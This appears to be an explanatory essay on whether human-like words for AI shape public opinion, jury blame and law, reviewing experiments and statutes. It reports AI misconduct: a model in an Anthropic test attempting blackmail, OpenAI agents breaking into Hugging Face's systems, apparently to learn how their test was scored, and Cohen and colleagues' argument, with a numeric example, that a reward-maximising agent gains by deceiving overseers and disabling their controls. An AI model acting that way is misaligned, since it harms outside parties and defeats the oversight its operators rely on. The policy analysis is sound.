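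Participants in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Hou and colleagues excluded people with training in computer science and people who failed a reading test, which reduced 900 responses to 815. On language models, 175 participants read the human-like text and 162 read the plain one. On recommendation systems, 191 read the human-like text and 190 read the plain one. The remaining 97 read a text warning of AI's dangers.

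The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society, with thirteen measures in all. Hou and colleagues compared the groups using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the ratio between the probability of the data if there is an effect and their probability if there is none. A factor of 7 in favor of no effect means the results were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference. The researchers treated factors below 3 as inconclusive.

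When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the results favored no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures, by factors of about 4 to 9. The factor was about 7 for loss of control, and between 6 and 7.5 for the responsibility of the user, the developer and the AI itself. The result was inconclusive only for whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. In every group, before and after reading, people on average ranked the AI as less responsible than its user or its developer.

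These figures are less decisive than they look, because a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect one expects. Hou and colleagues expected effects of around an eighth of each scale, or half a point on a five-point question. They also did the analysis expecting effects half as large, separately for each technology. The number of results favoring no effect, out of 26, fell from 17 to five, and the rest became inconclusive. The experiment is good evidence against a shift of half a point but weak evidence against a shift of a tenth of a point.

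The warning text had a much stronger effect. It combined excerpts from a report on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model tried to blackmail an executive. After reading it, people thought worse of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). The study compared the same people before and after reading, without a control group.

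The warning text had no clear effect on views about loss of control, the subject one would most expect it to influence, probably because the questionnaire used different statements before and after the reading. Beforehand, people said whether they agreed with mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they considered much stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement fell in all five groups, by 0.14 points among readers of the warning and by 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. Readers of the warning ended up more worried than everybody else, though Hou and colleagues did not test that difference. Readers of the articles on language models also ended up more worried than readers of the articles on recommendation systems, whichever vocabulary the articles used.

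### Labels on products and programs

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like descriptions make people trust a product more. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two programs that give legal recommendations, and described each product in both human-like and plain terms. For every pair, each of 954 people read a human-like description of one product and a plain description of the other, then chose between them. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people chose the one with the human-like description 2,544 times and the one with the plain description 2,441 times, a 51 to 49 split that could easily be due to chance.

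The preferred pitch varied by product. People tended to favor personal assistants with a human-like pitch. Of the two legal programs, "Judy" did better with the plain pitch and "JurisDecide" with the human-like one. With this many comparisons, a few such differences would probably appear by chance. Many participants explained their choices by what could go wrong, and one said AI could be trusted more with goods than with people.

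Some philosophers object to calling AI "trustworthy", because trust in the full sense involves expecting goodwill, and they prefer "reliable". Dorsch and Deroy (2025) compared the two words in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*. They had 241 people read about trustworthy AI and 237 about reliable AI, then judge cases in which a car's AI helps with planning, parking or steering. Average blame for the AI was 3.50 in one group and 3.52 in the other on a five-point scale, and ratings of its accountability were almost as close.

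The word "trustworthy" made people more likely to agree that automotive AI cares about our well-being. But they had read a definition in which trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so some may simply have repeated it. Even if the belief was real, it did not affect whom they blamed.

The strongest evidence that a label alone can matter comes from *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021). In its first experiment, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". People found "artificial intelligence" more human-like than most of the other terms. But the term they were given made no difference to whether they thought the system would do better than a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

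In the second experiment, 622 people read a few sentences about a worker called Chris, whose boss was a human manager, an "algorithm", an "artificial intelligence" or a system under one of four other names. In half of the stories the boss assigned him maintenance work, and in the other half it evaluated his performance from recorded phone calls. Average fairness ratings varied between terms by about a point out of 7 for the evaluation (3.00 to 4.05) and by about a third of a point for the maintenance work (5.56 to 5.91). The task affected the ratings more than the name did. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings when the system evaluated Chris and the worst when it assigned his work.

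### When the AI is an "artist"

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with a machine-learning program for $432,500. The sellers, a group of French artists, announced that an artificial intelligence had created it. The picture probably depended on code by another young artist, Robbie Barrat, who received none of the money.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, wrote two versions of a story. In one, a human artist used the AI as a tool, and in the other, the AI was an artist that acted independently. Readers of the second version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had developed the program, and less to the human artist. They also gave the technologist a larger share and the artist a smaller one when they divided about 400,000 dollars, either as a reward or as a fine for breaching copyright.

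In this experiment, anthropomorphic language shifted responsibility from one human to another rather than removing it altogether, as critics often fear. The shift would help someone in Robbie Barrat's position if the picture sold well and hurt them if it led to a fine. But Epstein and colleagues admit that their two versions differed in what the AI did as well as in how they described it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the AI's actions.

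*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports that people assigned more responsibility and punishment to autonomous AI systems and robots than to supervised ones, although they mostly thought that neither was aware of its actions. The study used "autonomous" in its technical sense, so participants were responding not just to the word but to information about supervision, which a court would also want.

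### Why the results differ

Hou and colleagues point out that few controlled experiments have measured how language affects people's views of AI. The existing experiments differ in two ways that may explain their results.

| Experiment | How much readers learned | Did the wording imply different facts? | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages | No | Little or none |
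| Inie and colleagues | A pitch of under 80 words | Hardly | None overall |
| Dorsch and Deroy | A definition and three short cases | Partly, since one definition mentioned ethics | None on blame |
| Langer and colleagues | A term, or a few sentences | Arguably, since a "statistical model" sounds like a particular technique | Some on fairness and trust |
| Epstein and colleagues | A short story | Yes | Clear, on responsibility and money |

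The third column fits the results better than the second, because Inie's participants also had little information and still showed no general preference. Langer and colleagues do expect labels to matter less when people know more, for example that a system was right in 95 percent of its tests. That would also fit the survey in which drivers thought hands-free driving safest when the system was called "Autopilot", since they heard almost nothing but the name. By the same reasoning, the label should matter less to a juror who has listened to engineers for a week.

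People may see AI as human-like however a text describes it. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which viewers watched an animation of plain triangles and circles and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and fear, though nobody had told them that the triangles wanted anything. If a few moving shapes can produce that reading, a chatbot that answers in fluent sentences surely can too, and replacing "thinks" with "processes" in an article may not undo it.

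### Jurors and judges

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a courtroom, but they did not vary the wording. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, they asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. In one case, fraudsters cloned a voice to fake a kidnapping, and in another, an AI system deleted a company's data. Participants divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the user and the AI itself. Among those who passed the attention checks, 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One participant gave it 65 percent for deleting important data without asking anyone.

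Nguyen and colleagues then told all participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Two participants had initially assigned 10 percent of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved the AI's 15 points to the company. The other ended with 25 percent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user. If the victim had lost 100,000 dollars in a state that reduces compensation by the victim's own share of the fault, the first participant's final answer would entitle her to 90,000 dollars and the second's to 75,000.

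Of the 97 answers that blamed the AI, 71 moved some of its share to the victim or the user. Part of this is arithmetic, because removing the AI and scaling up everyone else's share in proportion also raises the victim's. On a stricter measure that allows for this, the victim or the user still took on extra blame in 26 of 95 answers. Under California's AB 316, a defendant probably cannot ask a jury to assign fault to software, but Nguyen's results suggest that a jury that blames the software anyway may shift some of that blame to the injured person.

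Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw everyday AI systems as more human-like were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI. The correlations were about 0.1, and the data are consistent with no correlation. This is weak evidence about wording, because they measured the opinions people already had and did not try to change them. Two-thirds of the participants also gave AI the lowest possible rating for feeling both pain and pleasure, which left little variation that could correlate with blame.

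No experiment seems to have varied how lawyers or witnesses describe an AI system and then measured what jurors or judges decide. One would be easy to run with jurors. All of them could get the same evidence about permissions and testing, but half could hear that the agent "decided" to delete the files and half that the program deleted them.

Results from online volunteers may not hold for judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which professional judges and law students decided the same war crimes case. The judges were more likely than the students to favor a sympathetic defendant, and precedent influenced them less. In a later experiment, about which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, the judges did not favor the more sympathetic side. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on judges who receive advice from AI tools on bail and sentencing,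 and found large gaps in what is known about how judges react. That research concerns the tools' recommendations, not the words used to describe the tools.

None of the wording experiments tested legislators or officials. A member of parliament who works on a bill for two years hears from lobbyists, lawyers and engineers who all prefer different words, and has to defend the text in public. The wording might therefore affect them less than it affects a volunteer who reads for half an hour. It might also affect them more, because a word in an early draft can determine which questions the committee asks.

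All of these experiments were also short. Hou's participants took 38 minutes on average, and people in the plain-language groups had presumably spent years hearing that computers think, learn and decide. The experiments therefore measure only the effect of reading a few more pages with or without such language. They cannot show what people would believe about AI if they had never heard it described in human terms, and few such people remain to be studied.

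## Have the words drawn attention away from alignment risks, or towards them?

Nobody seems to have tested how legislators react to different words for AI, so the best evidence is the laws themselves. Critics of human-like language think it makes lawmakers worry about imaginary persons and overlook the companies that build AI. Some AI safety researchers worry that calling AI a mere tool makes lawmakers overlook systems that pursue goals and resist correction. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett thinks the label hardly matters if the law attaches duties to specific risks.

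The Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies makes both worries plausible, because it lists what each analogy brings to policymakers' attention. "Tool" suggests questions of reliability and engineering, while "agent" suggests goals, incentives and a gradual loss of human power. "Optimization process" suggests a system that pursues the wrong target, so a writer can describe alignment risks without comparing the system to a person. These are the survey's judgments about emphasis, and it did not measure whether the analogies changed what anybody paid attention to.

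### The case against human-like words

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, blame much of the fear of uncontrollable AI on a confusion about autonomy. To an engineer, they argue, a machine is autonomous if its actions depend on conditions it meets while running, without a person stepping in. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help, but its programmer fixed every step in advance. A robot that waters gardens according to the dampness of the soil is more autonomous. Its owner may not know which garden it is in, but she knows that it won't fly, because it has no wings. Lay people who hear the robot called autonomous may imagine that it has free will and interests of its own.

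Johnson and Verdicchio also describe "sociotechnical blindness", or forgetting the people who fund, design, launch and monitor a system. Their main example is a thought experiment by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a robot whose only goal is to play chess kills the person who tries to unplug it and breaks into computers to get more resources. They reply that somebody would have to give a chess robot the arm, the sensors and the software to kill, and that this person would be responsible. They answer Matthias's responsibility gap in the same way. He had imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and injures a child. They say the designers who let it gallop should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles.

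In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) argues that terms such as "learning" and "deciding" do no harm among specialists, who know how little they mean. They do harm when officials take them literally and let a program that supposedly understands things decide on welfare benefits or judge court cases. People must answer for their acts, but if a computer "acts" only metaphorically, "responsibility is blurred". Rehak would replace "decision" with "calculation" and "learning" with "changing configuration", and would drop "autonomy" and "agency".

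Replacing verbs may achieve little, since the experiment that did this with whole articles found almost no effect on readers' views. *Artifice and Intelligence* (Tucker, 2022) describes a better method. Emily Tucker directs a privacy research center at Georgetown University's law school, and the center stopped using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" that year. One of its rules is to name the companies responsible. Instead of writing that states use AI to check the identities of people who apply for unemployment benefits, the staff might write that states hire a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching software. This helps legislators see whom to regulate.

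Others have repeated the argument this year. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) of EPIC, an American privacy group, argue that human-like talk lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation, and that generative AI systems are "products—not people". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that such language in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers and institutions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects even to the term "artificial intelligence", arguing that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since it covers everything from protein folding to matching photographs of faces.

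EPIC recommends "automated systems" instead, a category that includes spam filters and navigation apps. That term has the advantage of covering Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme that probably would not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. But a category that groups spam filters with agents that can hack does little to draw attention to alignment risks.

The best evidence that words likening AI to humans misdirect lawmakers comes from *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019), which drew on a survey of experts and published policy documents. AI researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does technically, while policymakers compared systems with human thinking and behavior. The policymakers' definitions best fitted hypothetical future technologies, so a law that used them might have regulated those technologies and missed the software already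 in use.

That was a fair worry in 2019. Today even South Korea's definition, which lists human abilities, plainly covers a chatbot. For loss of control, a definition that also fits future systems has an advantage, because the danger grows as systems become more capable. Vivid language also doesn't always lead a writer to blame the machine. Gervais (2021), in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, calls AI machines a new "species" of intelligent agent but still assumes that the law can control them only through rules for humans.

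### The case against calling AI a tool

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, accept most of these complaints but reject the remedy. They quote Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that designers control how their machines behave, and answer that machine-learning systems are not fully under human control. They argue that people who rule out agency in machines will not notice when they hand over their own agency to them. Humans stay responsible whether or not machines have agency, just as an employer can be liable for hiring somebody carelessly.

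They do not use "agency" to mean consciousness or moral standing. In their account, a system has more of it the more it has of four qualities:

- It can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- It affects the world without a person in between.
- It behaves as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Its decisions build on one another over a long period.

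A search engine has little agency in this sense, because a student using it for a literature review must choose the papers and write the review herself. A program that is given the subject, then finds the papers and writes the review, has more agency. A factory robot may work all night with nobody present and still have little, because it stays within the factory and affects only the product. The word "autonomous" alone is therefore a poor guide to danger, and Chan and colleagues come close to Rehak on this point.

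One of their examples, a recommendation system trained to keep people watching over the long term, is already in use. Such a system may score better by changing what its users like than by finding what they like now, even if nobody instructs it to. A legislator who thinks of the system as software that processes preferences has little reason to ask whether it alters them.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, go much further. Their argument, published in the journal *Science*, concerns systems that plan over long periods far better than people do:

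1. A developer gives such a system the objective of maximizing its reward.
2. At some point, people may withhold the reward.
3. The system can then get more reward by taking people out of the loop, if it has the opportunity, so it has an incentive to deceive them and thwart their control.
4. Tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable system.
5. Governments should therefore forbid developers to build such systems, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

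A system can have an "incentive" in the sense used here without having feelings. Suppose a system earns one point for each day of work over 100 days, and its operators intend to stop the points after day 10. If it lets them, it earns 10 points. If it spends two days disabling their controls, earning nothing on those days, it earns 98. A program that compares the totals and picks the larger one will disable the controls. The weak step in this argument is the assumption that training produces a system that maximizes its total in this way, because a system can earn high rewards in training without comparing totals.

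*Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading models as increasingly capable generalist agents that are rapidly developing skills such as deception, persuasion and long-term planning. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes basing rules on the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a problem for Johnson and Verdicchio, who called it misleading to imagine a machine with a harmless goal that breaks into computers, and argued that a harmful act needs a matching command in the machine's software. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, apparently to learn how a test was scored. They were taking a hacking test, so this was far less strange than a murderous chess robot, but nobody seems to have told them to attack that company. The argument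 about commands works for a robot that lacks an arm, but less well for an agent that writes its own commands and can reach a network.

Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that people decided to build the agents, run the test and rely on faulty isolation. That is a good argument about blame, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes a similar one. But it does not support Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that designers control the behavior, because people can be responsible for behavior they do not control.

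### Schuett's advice to name the risk

Schuett argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, revised after the EU's 2021 proposal) that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to decide what a law covers. He derives six requirements for a legal definition from American and European law and good drafting practice. It must not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Existing definitions of AI fail the most important requirements. Definitions based on achieving goals would cover a game-playing program that needs no regulation, and some would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians, because it fails to achieve its goals just when it is most dangerous.

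Schuett would define a law's scope by what creates the risk, which may be how developers made a system, what people use it for or what it can do. For example, a law might cover police use of facial recognition built on a particular kind of machine learning. He thought the 2021 proposal already came close to this. He called the term "AI" an "empty shell" in that text, presumably there for communication, because the annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses determined the scope. If he is right, debate about whether the word "intelligence" overstates what machines can do has little bearing on what the law requires.

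Schuett's approach is harder to apply to systems that match or exceed people at most mental tasks. He doubts that anyone can define such general ability precisely, so he suggests regulating abilities that could lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement. He defines this as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, that might include a film recommender that keeps adjusting to its viewers. He thinks definitions based on ability alone cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, so he recommends combining several elements.

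A more serious problem is that the 2021 proposal, which Schuett praised, contained no rules for general-purpose models. Its drafters had listed risks by use, and these models have no single use. Schuett can reply that he advised the Commission to add capabilities to its criteria, and a law that did so might have included the models. But people can list only the risks they think of, and the words they use may affect which ones those are.

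His advice is also more useful to legislators than to those who apply old rules to new machines. According to the Institute for Law & AI, lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals in war, and each comparison leads to a different conclusion about whether the weapons are lawful.

### When does a word change an outcome?

It is easy to find a human-like word in a bad law and blame the word. A stricter test has three conditions:

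1. The word came before the outcome.
2. No other cause explains the outcome.
3. A similar case with different words turned out differently.

One of the Institute for Law & AI's historical examples shows why the second condition matters. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to regard computers as "tools to think with". The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987. Meanwhile the United States was spending a billion dollars on a program to build "machines that think". The two countries' vocabulary differed before their research did. But hostility to American science could explain both the Soviet vocabulary and the choice of research, so the example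 does not prove that the words had an effect of their own.

Few real cases will pass such a strict test, and a word that fails it may still have contributed to the outcome.

### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's 2017 request to study "electronic persons" meets the first condition, because the draft described robots as learning and deciding before it proposed a legal status for them. It does not clearly meet the others. Members also worried about how victims could prove their claims, which is another possible cause of the request, and in 2020 the Parliament rejected personhood for these systems although it still called them "autonomous".

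Rehak's side could answer that the vocabulary determined which question was debated, even if it did not determine the answer. Officials and experts argued about robots as persons, while the draft's warning about losing control of AI had disappeared from the text. This reply is partly right. But the warning itself described AI that surpasses human intellect, so removing every human-like phrase from the draft would have removed the warning too.

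### The missing models

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act is a useful test of the opposite worry, because it defined AI in the plain vocabulary that critics prefer, with terms such as "software", "techniques" and "human-defined objectives". In 2023, Chan and colleagues complained that neither the proposal nor the British approach covered the development of agentic systems, whose risks do not depend on one sector or use.

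The plain wording came first, but other causes are easy to find. The Commission was following the usual approach of product law, and general-purpose models were not yet in wide use. The Council's 2022 text does not show whether the third condition is met, because it added a section on general-purpose systems and put "autonomy" into the definition at the same time.

Replacing "software" with "autonomous agents" in the 2021 definition would not have helped, because a model without a specific purpose would still have been subject to almost no duties. The phrase "intended purpose" caused the problem, and it did so as a rule of product law, however the drafters pictured the machine. This is good evidence for Schuett's view that what matters is where the duties attach.

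Chan and colleagues reasonably answer that officials who think software does what its maker intends will also find it natural to regulate it by intended purpose. They may be right, but product law regulated by intended purpose long before anybody argued about AI agents.

### Bans on AI personhood

The early American laws against AI personhood fail the first condition because their sponsors were mainly thinking about animals and rivers. Newer bills do respond to people describing chatbots in human terms, but they fail the second condition because some of their sponsors also had religious reasons.

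Oklahoma's sponsors also wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI. Legislators in California had the same aim, but their AB 316 pursues it without mentioning personhood. Of the four cases, this comes closest to showing that different words lead to a different outcome, because the language of personhood led Oklahoma to a rule about machines, while California wrote about defendants and arrived at a rule about companies. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two states differ in much besides vocabulary.

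The bans also pose a problem for critics of human-like language. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji want everyone to be clear that these systems are products and not people. Ohio's declaration that AI is nonsentient and cannot be a person would write the second part of that message into law, but it would not help an injured patient. Tucker could reply that her rules require writers to name the companies responsible and to attribute agency to people. California met that standard, but Ohio's declaration did not.

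### Laws on frontier models

Warnings about "loss of control" preceded the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for developers of the most capable models. But the models improved enormously between the warnings and the laws, which could explain the laws whatever the danger was called. Such language was also not enough by itself to produce a law, since the European Parliament's demand for human control in 2017 did not directly lead to one.

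Within a single clause, however, a word can change the outcome. California's verb "evading" may not cover a model that keeps running because of an engineer's typing error, while the plainer wording of the EU's code of practice may. No court has ruled on this, but the difference would come from the text alone. The example gives people who fear rogue AI a reason to share Rehak's preference for plain words, because a human-like verb may make the rule narrower than the risk.

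Removing all such words would be a mistake, because some, such as "deception", help testers know what to look for. Chan and colleagues' four qualities could serve as a compromise, because they describe goals and planning without attributing a mind to the system.

Cohen and colleagues would also object that these laws rely on developers to assess their own models, since step 4 of their argument is that tests will probably miss the tendency that matters most. The Hugging Face agents misbehaved during a test and people found out, which is some evidence that testing still works on present systems, but little can be inferred from it about far more capable ones. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is closer to what Cohen and colleagues want, since it would forbid development, but its loose list of forbidden abilities shows how hard it is to define "sufficiently capable" in law.

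### From attention to duties

Arguments about vocabulary usually concern what lawmakers pay attention to, but attention makes nobody safer if lawmakers focus on the wrong risk or require nothing about the right one. The table therefore sorts the texts by what they require on alignment-relevant risks.

| Text | Risk it addresses | Duty on developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 resolution, on electronic persons | Victims with nobody to sue | None | Attention to a different risk |
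| 2017 resolution, on human control | Loss of control | None | Attention to the right risk, no duty |
| 2021 proposal for the AI Act | Harmful uses | Many, but tied to the intended purpose | Duties that fit a different risk |
| State bans on AI personhood | AI systems with legal rights | None | Attention to a different risk |
| AI Act, recital 110 | Loss of control, among others | None from the recital itself | Attention to the right risk, no duty |
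| EU code of practice | Loss of control, among others | To assess the risk | A duty that fits, for developers that sign |
| California's SB 53 | Evading control, among others | To assess the risk and report some incidents | A duty that fits in part, since many incidents need not be reported |

The recital and the code describe nearly the same danger. The code is more useful because it tells particular developers what they must do, as Schuett would predict. His view explains less well how the danger got into either text. From the 2016 draft in Brussels to the laws of 2025, people had to keep describing systems that might not do what their makers want, which is hard to do without words for goals.

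The Hugging Face break-in is hard to describe in a way that helps a legislator. A good account would be that OpenAI ran a test with faulty isolation, and that its agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how they were being scored. This follows Tucker's rule of naming the company, though not her rule against attributing agency to machines, and it includes the goal that Chan and colleagues think a legislator needs to hear about. Reporting only that software sent commands to an outside company's servers would be accurate, but it would not tell a legislator what went wrong or whom to regulate. Reporting that rogue agents schemed to attack a company would leave out the people who ran the test.
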